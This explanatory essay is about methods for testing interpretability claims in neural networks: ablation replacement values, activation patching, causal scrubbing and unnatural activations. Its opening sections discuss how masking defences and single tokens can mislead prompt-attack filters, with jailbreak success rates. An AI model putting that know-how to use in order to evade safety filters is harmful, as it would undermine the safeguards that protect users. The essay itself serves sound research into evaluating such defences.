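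A single token can also make a filter refuse a harmless request. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting one token common in attack data raised refusals of harmless prompts by 40% to 50%, while inserting a comparable token not associated with attacks had no such effect. Masking can therefore mislead a filter by removing a token it uses to recognise an attack, or by introducing a filler it associates with attacks. For example, a filter trained on gibberish strings might flag a harmless question after a defence has scrambled it.

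### Separating the causes

The comparison tokens in that experiment are a useful model for testing masking defences. The filter received an inserted token in both conditions, so the insertion itself couldn't account for the difference. A similar test of SmoothLLM would change one thing at a time:

| Condition | What it adds to the condition above |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, one answer | Starting point |
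| Original prompt, vote over ten answers | The vote |
| Ten copies with fluent edits, then a vote | Changed wording |
| Ten copies with random characters, then a vote | Unfamiliar text |

If refusals fall only for the randomly edited prompts, unfamiliar text is the likely cause. The fluent edits should be as large as the random ones, for instance by changing the same number of words. People should also check that both kinds of edited prompt still convey the same request, because a fluent edit can change the meaning more than a typo does. The judge should assess each answer against the original request, without being told which version of the prompt produced it.

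Semantic smoothing only roughly matches the fluent condition. Phi-4's attack success rate was 32% with rewritten prompts and 38% with random character swaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rewrites and swaps were also not matched in size, and the two defences used different numbers of copies.

A simpler check would alter only words unrelated to the harm, such as greetings or scene-setting, much as the black patches on the brain scans covered irrelevant regions. If refusals still fall, it is probably not because the model lost information about the harmful request. This check works best on plain harmful requests, because in a jailbreak the scene-setting may be part of the attack.

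Pratap and colleagues propose a different test, scrambling more characters to see whether borderline models comply even more often. This would help rule out chance as the explanation, but not a change in the prompt's meaning, because heavier scrambling also hides more words. With enough scrambling, the prompt becomes unreadable and harmful answers should become rarer again, whatever caused the earlier increase.

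Restoring the original text also doesn't show whether a change did harm by hiding information or merely by looking unfamiliar to the model. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the tokens of misspelled words in maths problems with the correct ones, and accuracy returned to normal in all four models tested. The paper acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the repaired input is the original input. It concludes that the damage lies in the tokens and not in the model's reasoning, but accuracy would have recovered whichever way the typos did harm.

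Each condition should also include harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. If an alteration lowers refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, the filter has become more lenient, and lowering the blocking threshold might correct it. But if refusals of harmful prompts fall while refusals of harmless ones rise, the filter has become worse at distinguishing the two, which changing the threshold can't fix.

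## What should replace a component that is switched off inside a network?

Researchers also ablate parts of the network itself, and must then decide what should replace the missing output. As a network processes a text, each part produces a list of numbers called an activation. The main parts of a language model are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which work on each position separately. Every part reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it, so a change to one part can affect all the parts after it.

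Researchers look for circuits, the small sets of parts and connections that produce a particular behaviour, by ablating parts of a network and measuring how its output changes. The most studied circuit, in the 2019 language model GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". An auditor could use the same method to look for the parts behind a safety filter's verdicts.

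Leaving a part's output out of the running total is the same as adding zeros to it, so this is a substitution too.

### Five replacement values

Let $A(x)$ be the activation of part $A$ on the input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the output of the model $M$ when an experimenter overwrites that activation with $a$. The common choices are:

| Ablation | Output of the ablated model | What the later parts receive |
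|---|---|---|
| Zero | $M_A(x, 0)$ | Zeros |
| Mean | $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ | The part's average activation over many inputs $X'$ |
| Noise | $M_A(x, A(x) + \varepsilon)$ with $\varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | The real activation plus random noise |
| Resample | $M_A(x, A(X'))$ | The part's activation on another input, drawn at random |
| Optimal | $M_A(x, a^*)$ | The constant $a^*$ that does the least damage |

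Unlike the other replacements, adding noise keeps some of the original activation. Researchers usually add it to the embeddings of a few key words, not to a component deep inside the network. Counterfactual ablation is a more careful form of resampling that takes the replacement activation from a prompt that differs only in the relevant detail, such as the names.

The mean of a component's outputs can be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component represents the month as one of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. The mean of the twelve points is the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any month. The centre has no direction, so a later component that reads the month from the point's direction receives an input it was never trained to handle.

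If a network represents months as points on a circle, resampling the whole activation gives a point on the circle, though usually for the wrong month. Resampling only one coordinate can give a point off the circle. If January is at $(1, 0)$ and April at $(0, 1)$, for example, combining January's first coordinate with April's second gives $(1, 1)$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes, swapping single coordinates will eventually produce such unnatural points.

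Replacing a component's activations with their mean can even do more damage than setting them to zero. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested networks that classify small photographs. These networks contain feature maps, which are grids of activations that record where a pattern occurs in the image. The researchers fixed more and more of these maps, either at zero or at their average over the training data, and found that zeroing did significantly less damage.

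A likely reason is that these networks turn every negative number into zero before passing it on. Zero is therefore a common value and means the pattern is absent, while the average represents a faint trace of the pattern, which may be rarer in real images. An attention head's output has no such natural "off" value.

### Missing information and false signals

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement does damage: deletion, which removes information about the input that later components needed, and spoofing, which inserts information that was never there. A spoofed signal can make the model treat the input as a different, ordinary input, or it can contradict the other components and put the network in a state it never encountered in training. Only the contradictory signal is off-distribution, so keeping every value natural doesn't prevent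 spoofing.

To see the difference, imagine a head that signals whether the first or the second name in a sentence occurs twice. The model uses the signal to give the other name a probability of 0.95. Now compare two replacements, measuring the damage by the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions:

- A neutral constant leaves the model undecided, with a probability of 0.50 for each name. The damage is 0.49.
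- Resampling inserts the signal from another sentence. Half the time this happens to be correct and does no damage. The other half, the model gives 0.95 to the wrong name, and the damage is 2.65. The average is 1.32.

Both replacements remove all the head's information about this sentence, but resampling does more than twice the damage. The extra 0.83 comes from false signals, even though the head produces each of them on some input.

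To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson look for the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the ablated model's prediction with the original one. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so gradient descent starts from the mean and improves it step by step, while the model's weights stay fixed.

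No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than $a^*$, the best constant. The average damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond that of $a^*$ comes from spoofing, because $a^*$ reveals no more about the input than the other replacements do. Even $a^*$ may cause some spoofing, since a component may have no perfectly neutral value.

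They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the sentences with two names. The second column below gives each method's result for the median component. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Match with counterfactual ranking |
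|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this estimate, about two thirds of the damage from using the mean, and almost nine tenths of the damage from using zeros, comes from the replacement itself. Resampling did worse than the mean, as expected if false signals cause much of the harm. Similarly, in the tests on BERT, plausible words lowered accuracy more than a mask token did.

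### Is the smallest effect the right one?

Replacing a part's output with the optimal constant can hide what the part contributes, because the constant can supply anything that all the test prompts have in common. If the answer to every prompt were "Paris", a constant could push the model towards "Paris", and the part that normally recalls the city would seem useless. That result would be correct for Li and Janson, who ask only what a part contributes that depends on the particular input, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know where the model stores the fact.

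Gradient descent optimizes the replacement value $a^*$ only for low loss, so $a^*$ can be far from the component's usual activations and still increase the loss very little.

The problem could get worse when researchers test a circuit, because they replace everything outside it and train many constants together. For circuits with 1,000 connections, Li and Janson found that optimal ablation did 32% less damage than counterfactual ablation, 62% less than mean ablation and 88% less than resampling. They take this as evidence that small circuits account for more of the model's behaviour than researchers had thought. Some of the improvement may come from constants that set up the task for the circuit, for instance by making the model more likely to answer with a name.

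The benchmark *MIB* (2025) offers a partial check because it includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. With the same fast search method, mean replacement values scored 0.78 at identifying the circuit's connections, optimal values 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Optimal ablation had no advantage over the mean in this test, but the benchmark used a less compute-intensive version of optimal ablation, which trained the constants separately from the search for the circuit.

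For the name task in GPT-2, circuits found with counterfactual values had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal values. But the benchmark also used counterfactual values to measure the error, which its creators say favours circuits found in the same way. The blur baseline had a similar advantage when blurred pixels filled the gaps.

Ablating a component can also have a small effect because another part takes over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than usual and partly made up for the loss. Better replacement values don't solve this, because the ablated part may have mattered a great deal before it was ablated.

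*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablation finds such backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random values and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance. A method that ablates heads jointly scored between 0.941 and 0.974, whichever replacement it used. In this test, the choice of which heads to ablate together mattered more than the choice of replacement.

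### Adding noise to the Eiffel Tower

Some experiments damage the prompt first and then restore one component of the network at a time. For example, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". Researchers damage the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that the prediction fails, then copy in the original activation of a single component. If "Paris" returns, that component probably carries the relevant information.

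*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds strong noise to the embeddings of the key words. The other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", so the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text.

Earlier work with noise suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak in those layers with noise, but with word replacement it was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, word replacement produced the stronger peak.

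On the sentences with two names, the methods also disagreed about which heads mattered. With noise, one head seemed to harm the model's performance, although earlier work had found that it helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network in ways that go beyond hiding information. In the name task, certain attention heads copy the answer from an earlier position. On clean sentences, they place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they place 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the wrong one. This is weak evidence, because a model that had only lost the information about which name occurs twice might also divide its attention.

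In a more convincing experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the signals that the copying heads mainly depend on, which come from a group of earlier heads. This fully restored the model's preference for the right name after word replacement (1.04, where 1 is the undamaged level), but reached only 0.49 after noise. The noise had apparently disturbed something else that the copying heads need. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and they tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters.

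Noise can also make important layers harder to distinguish from unimportant ones. Li and Janson repeated the test on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noise. The largest effect they report for five neighbouring attention layers rose from 20.2% to 42.6%, while the average effect in a stretch of apparently unimportant layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Noise made a peak look flatter here but sharper in Zhang and Nanda's comparison, so no simple correction would fix both.

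Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement wherever a suitable pair of prompts exists. But it finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden, which can't reveal a part that responds to political leaders in general.

### How good is the best-known circuit?

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. The discoverers of GPT-2's name circuit did this with means. For each name they took the logit, the raw score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities, and calculated how much of the full model's preference for the correct name remained:

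$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $d$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong name, measured first with only the circuit intact and then in the full model. The circuit scored 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated the score with other reasonable choices. Some gave more than 100%, which means that the circuit scored the correct name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave less than 0%, which means that the circuit scored the wrong name higher. Resampling gave clearly lower scores than means when they ablated whole parts, but the difference was not significant when they ablated single connections. Ablating connections instead of whole parts raised the score. The version closest to the discoverers' description of the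 circuit had a median score well above 100%.

The order of the arithmetic also mattered. The discoverers averaged the preferences over all the sentences and then divided. Dividing for each sentence first and then averaging gave a much higher figure, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. An average of 87% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

Miller and colleagues explain part of the disagreement with a tiny network that researchers built directly from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network reads a string of characters and reports, at each character, the share so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every string. Zeroing this connection destroys the position information, so the connection belongs to the circuit, but resampling replaces the information with an identical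 copy, so the connection seems unnecessary.

An earlier study tested three automatic search methods against the circuit that zeroing implies, although the methods themselves relied on resampling. None recovered the circuit completely. When Miller and colleagues applied the methods to single connections and tested them against the circuit that resampling implies, all three recovered it perfectly.

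They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing a component's output with zeros suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to answer with a name, while replacing it with its mean suits one who takes that decision for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. So two researchers can report different circuits for the same sentences without either being wrong. But a low score can still come from false signals rather than a different task.

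Replacement methods also have no fixed order from mildest to most damaging. Li and Janson found that replacing single parts with zeros did the most damage. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), circuits likewise had to be larger to maintain performance with zeros than with means. But in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zeros made the circuit look best. When only the circuit remained, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling. Zeroing everything else also removes the parts that normally lower the predicted token's score, which can leave that score higher than in the intact model.

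The choice of replacement can also determine whether an effect seems to exist. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled activations ($p \le 0.028$) but in none with means, and it disappeared with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage depended on the resampled activations and did not show real specialization.

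### Conclusions that survive a different value

Some results hardly depend on the replacement. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a few heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value tailored to each prompt.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked a broader set of conclusions. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they compared the accuracy lost after ablating the task's own circuit with the accuracy lost after ablating another task's circuit. They also measured necessity, which is the accuracy lost after ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost after ablating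 a random set of the same size, divided by the original accuracy.

Their main experiments used zeros, and they repeated them with means. These are the averages for one of their two methods of finding circuits:

| Measure | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Specificity, single neurons | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Necessity, heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 |
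| Necessity, single neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Whether the replacement values were zeros or means, ablating another task's attention heads and MLP blocks did about as much harm to a task as ablating its own. Circuits made of single neurons, the smallest units inside MLP blocks, were much more specific to their task. The accuracy losses under zeros and means had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and of 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

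The design probably helps because each measure compares two ablations that use the same replacement value, so part of the network's reaction to that value cancels out. This cancellation doesn't occur when measuring the accuracy loss from a single ablation. It is also incomplete, since with the other method of finding circuits, the necessity of neuron circuits in one Llama model fell from 0.49 with zeros to 0.36 with means. Li and Subramani tested only these two values, neither of which depends on the particular input, so their conclusions have not yet been tested with resampled or optimal values.

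## Does resampling from real inputs make the test fair?

Resampling has a clear advantage over zeros, means and noise because it replaces part of the network's activity with values the same part produced on another input. But the rest of the network is still processing the original input, and the combination may never occur naturally.

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a test based entirely on resampling. The test requires a precise hypothesis about how a network does a task, including what each important part computes and which other parts it depends on. An algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should not hurt performance, making all the swaps in the same run. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

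### One run, many inputs

Suppose a small network reads three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is above 3. Parts A, B and C each receive all three numbers, and part D turns their outputs into an answer. According to the hypothesis, A checks the first number, B checks the second, D answers yes if either check succeeds, and the third number and C are irrelevant.

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the answer:

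1. Draw an input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is yes.
2. Only D's yes or no should matter, so choose another input for which D should also answer yes, such as (8, 0, 4). On this input, A's check should succeed and B's should fail.
3. For A, choose any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, choose one whose second number isn't, such as (2, 3, 6). For C, choose any input at all.
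4. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from another random input. Do the same for B, but keep the 3.
5. Run each part on its own input, let D combine the results, and compare the answer with the correct one from step 1.

The parts might end up with these inputs:

| Part | What the hypothesis requires | Input |
|---|---|---|
| A | First number above 3 | (4, 9, 0) |
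| B | Second number not above 3 | (7, 3, 5) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 7, 2) |

If the hypothesis is right, D still answers yes. If A really checks whether the first number is above 4, its check now fails and D wrongly answers no.

After many such runs, the researcher compares the average loss $L$ of the scrubbed network with that of the intact one:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

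$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the network's answers are randomly matched with the wrong inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps did not increase the loss on average. The score can be negative or exceed 100%.

### Why not zeros or means?

Redwood argues for resampling on the grounds that researchers who call a part of a network irrelevant usually mean that later parts don't rely on its output for information about the current input, though they may rely on the output's usual range and spread. Researchers could test the stronger claim that nothing uses the output by replacing it with enormous numbers, which would break almost any network. Replacing it with the output from a random input preserves the range and spread but removes the link to the current input. Using zeros or means removes the spread too, so it tests a slightly different network.

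One of Redwood's examples is a network with three modules, trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The network normally uses the first two modules but falls back on the third when the second outputs zeros. Zeroing the second module triggers this fallback, so the module seems irrelevant even though the network was using it. Resampling doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops.

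Replacing part of a network with its mean activation can mislead in a different way. Suppose the network predicts a quantity, and the mean activation happens to push its predictions up. The replacement will look harmful on data where the predictions were already too high, and helpful where they were too low.

Li and Janson's objection that resampling inserts false signals matters less here than it did for measuring a part's contribution. If later parts really don't use the information, a false version of it can't affect them. Resampling is therefore a sensible way to check that a part is irrelevant, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a relevant part contributes.

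### What does a score of 72% mean?

Redwood first tried the method on a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had already studied this network and thought that three attention heads were responsible for most of its behavior. Two of them checked that the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The third checked that no closing bracket came too early.

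Redwood then added claims about how these heads get their information. The score was 88% with details for the first two heads, 84% with details for the third, and 72% with details for all three. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, and a single run of the most specific one combined up to 51 inputs. Redwood concluded that the account was reasonably accurate but subtly wrong in several ways.

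The second test concerned induction, a model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence. For instance, if "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, the model predicts "Potter". Redwood's simple account of how a two-layer language model does this scored only 35%. The score rose to 86% when the researchers revised the account to let the relevant heads compare three consecutive tokens and to include other routes for information.

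These numbers are hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote a few months later that he had been wrong to think he knew what they meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was essentially correct, but it was unclear whether explanations with the lower scores were good enough to use. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

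In a later review, Shlegeris called the negative results from causal scrubbing its main contribution, and said they had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He suspected that few others had adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, which he thought was fair. Another commenter worried that the method is too strict. A third had applied a version of it to networks that do modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times, and found that the existing explanation held up well. So good explanations can pass, at least in small networks that follow a neat algorithm.

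The rules for swapping cause part of the difficulty. Two activations are interchangeable only if the hypothesis gives them exactly the same value, so a part of the model that tracks a continuous quantity can't receive an activation from an input where that quantity is even slightly different. Redwood admits that being this strict about swaps is inconsistent with accepting imperfect scores.

### How a false hypothesis passes

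Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The error was zero for the correct order and generally grew as the hypothesized order got further from it.

A second program exposed a weakness. It should add up several numbers, the last of which is always −1 or 1, but it adds 2 too many. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

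| Real last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | The same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The swaps change the error in half of the runs, but the changes cancel out and the average error is still 2. Shuffled answers have an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

Their other example of cancellation is less convincing. A program is supposed to report whether two bits differ but returns the first one. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit leaves the average error at 0.5, which they count as a perfect score. But shuffled answers also have an error of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero.

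A false hypothesis can even improve performance. Redwood's appendix describes a game in which a model is asked to guess a bit that it can't work out. A correct guess earns 2 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, while a wrong guess loses 1 point on easy questions and 20 on hard ones. The model maximizes its expected score by guessing on easy questions and answering "I don't know" on hard ones, which earns no points.

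Now suppose someone claims that the model answers hard questions correctly. For a hard question whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing can then swap in any question on which the model supposedly answers 1. Half the time this is an easy question on which the model really did guess 1, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 points per question, because the swaps were chosen using the correct answers.

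Leaving something out of a hypothesis can have a similar effect. GPT-2's name circuit includes heads that make copying a name less likely. If every test sentence calls for copying, these heads only hurt performance, and scrambling their outputs reduces that harm. The improvement can hide the damage caused by a gap elsewhere in the hypothesis. Random errors can also shrink. If two parts always make the same error, their total has four times the variance of one part, but only twice the variance if their activations come from different inputs.

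Comparing the original and scrubbed outputs for each input would expose many of these cases. Redwood prefers to compare averages because a good hypothesis would otherwise have to explain random noise in the outputs, which may not help predict how the network will behave elsewhere. A critic replied that a rule with no net effect on one dataset can be decisive on another. The critic's argument seems stronger when the goal is to predict how a safety filter will handle new attacks.

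Redwood also suggests letting an opponent add to the hypothesis whichever detail changes the score most. In the game, the opponent could require hard questions to be swapped only with other hard ones, which would remove the extra points. But Redwood doesn't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network into incompatible parts. In reply to Scheurer and colleagues, one of the method's developers said it would have been better to describe the test as checking a strong prediction of the hypothesis. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so passing the test doesn't prove the hypothesis right.

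### The dataset decides which swaps exist

One of Scheurer and colleagues' programs checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis that it checks whether $x_0 > x_1$ passes perfectly on numbers from 1 to 9, where the two comparisons are equivalent. They differ if only one number is negative. For −1 and 2, the first comparison is true and the second is false, but this difference can't show up in a dataset of positive numbers.

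Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together. If every harmful prompt in a dataset contains the word "poison", a part of a safety filter that detects harm looks the same as one that detects the word. Someone who mistook one for the other would still get a perfect score, but would misunderstand how the filter treats other requests.

Very specific hypotheses have the opposite problem, because the dataset may contain nothing to swap in. Redwood gives the example of a text with a particular first name and surname at several exact positions. Probably no other text matches it, so the algorithm can only replace the text with itself.

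### Real parts, unreal whole

A failed test might also mislead if the swaps put the network in a state it never reaches naturally. Redwood considered this when deciding whether irrelevant activations should come from one input or several. Its algorithm takes all the irrelevant activations that feed into the same part from a single random input. The researchers wanted combinations of activations to stay "somewhat reasonable", but weren't sure which of the usual correlations mattered.

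The earlier mixture of January and April showed how real values can combine into an unnatural one. To prove the point in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues suppose that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Two of them, on the edge of the disc, are

$$h_1 = c + (r, 0), \qquad h_2 = c + (0, r)$$

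Taking the first coordinate from $h_1$ and the second from $h_2$ gives $c + (r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

The new point is therefore outside the disc.

If natural activations lie only on the circle itself, almost every mixture is unnatural. Taking one coordinate from each of two random points on the circle gives a point outside it half the time and inside it the other half.

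The general version of the proof assumes that mixing natural activations never produces an unnatural one. For each coordinate, we choose any value it takes in some real activation. Starting from an activation with the first value, we copy in the second value from an activation that has it, then the third, until all the chosen values are in place. By the assumption, the result is natural, so every combination of values must occur naturally. Among shapes without dents or holes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes satisfy this.

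The argument also applies when each "coordinate" is the whole output of an attention head. Swapping head outputs independently is therefore guaranteed to avoid unnatural combinations only if every combination of those outputs can occur naturally, which is unlikely for heads that process the same text.

An unnatural combination can support a false conclusion. In another of their examples, a network decides by the sign of

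$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

Suppose an activation contains four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$. On real inputs, $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the decision. One input produces $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and a positive output $y$. Another produces $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ and a negative $y$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second input to the first gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, and $y$ becomes −1. The sign changes only because the swap breaks the equality between $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the test wrongly suggests that $h_2$ carries the decision. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks.

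### Three methods that left the normal range

To see whether unnatural activations are common in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations, in order to turn an example of one group into an example of the other. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with 100 texts and four token positions in each.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features and then rebuilds them. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations from the same model with real ones.
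- Boundless distributed alignment search learns which directions in the space of activations represent a given variable, then copies the values along those directions from one input to another. They tested 1,000 altered activations from a 7-billion-parameter model.

The gap between altered and natural activations was measured with the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations, even for methods that reliably changed the model's behaviour as intended.

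This shows that the activations changed in unusual ways, but not that the explanations based on them are wrong. The three methods also differ from causal scrubbing, which usually swaps a part's whole output, so the measurements don't show how unnatural causal scrubbing's combinations are.

### When does an unnatural activation matter?

A change to an activation is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next step multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result unchanged, because $W(h + v) = Wh$, although the activation itself may look strange. Grant and colleagues add that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. The same change could mislead someone who studies the individual multiplications inside that step, because those do change.

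They call a change pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They illustrate this with a network of three units, which assigns an input to class A if the total output of the units is above zero. There are two kinds of input in each class. Mean-difference patching shifts the B activations by the average difference between the classes:

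| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Natural B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shifted B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of shifted activation now count as A, so the intervention seems to work, but the first kind does so through unit 3, which no natural input activates.

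As a check, Grant and colleagues move the shifted activations to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A activations. The total drops to zero, and they take this to confirm that the original effect came from an unnatural activation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both shifted activations end up exactly halfway between the natural ones, a point the network never produces either, like the centre of the circle of months.

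A hidden effect can also stay dormant until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can produce a third answer, C. With natural activations, the signal has to exceed 1.25 to do this, but after the shift, 0.75 is enough for the first kind of B. An experimenter who only tested signals below 0.75 would see nothing wrong, and nobody can test every possible context.

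*Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (2023) showed that swapping part of an activation can succeed through a normally dormant pathway. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), other researchers have disputed how common this is.

### Training the swaps to look natural

Distributed alignment search learns its directions by rewarding swaps that change the network's answer as predicted. A swap that succeeds through a hidden pathway earns the same reward as any other. Grant and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which penalizes swapped activations for differing from natural ones:

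$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{2}\left\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\right\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\|\hat{h}\|\,\|h_{\text{CL}}\|}\right)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the activation after the swap. The target $h_{\text{CL}}$, called a counterfactual latent vector, is the average of natural activations that have the values $\hat{h}$ is supposed to represent. For example, if a swap should produce "large" and "red", the target is the average activation over real cases of large red things. $\epsilon$ sets the penalty's strength, and the model's own weights don't change.

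On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. The clearest numbers come from artificial activations with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. There, Grant and colleagues trained the directions either on behaviour alone or on a version of the penalty alone, restricted to the meaningful directions:

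| Training | Earth mover's distance | Swaps with the predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Penalty | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The distance fell by 78%. The penalty also improved results when the directions were learned from one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But those runs used three combinations of the loss terms, so the choice of loss may explain part of this relationship.

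The artificial data also suits the method, because activations with the same values form a single compact cluster and their average lies inside it. In a real network, these activations might form a ring or several separate clusters.

A smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the hidden pathways are gone. The penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious differences, so it may mostly remove the harmless ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a first step that lowers the risk.

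### An alarm for unusual activations

Another option is to leave the swaps as they are and flag the suspicious ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library with such a check for studying reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. The library can replace a part's activation on a preferred answer with its activation on a worse one and measure how the score changes.

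The check first records each part's activations on ordinary examples and calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation $a$, which measures how far $a$ is from the mean relative to the normal spread in each direction:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

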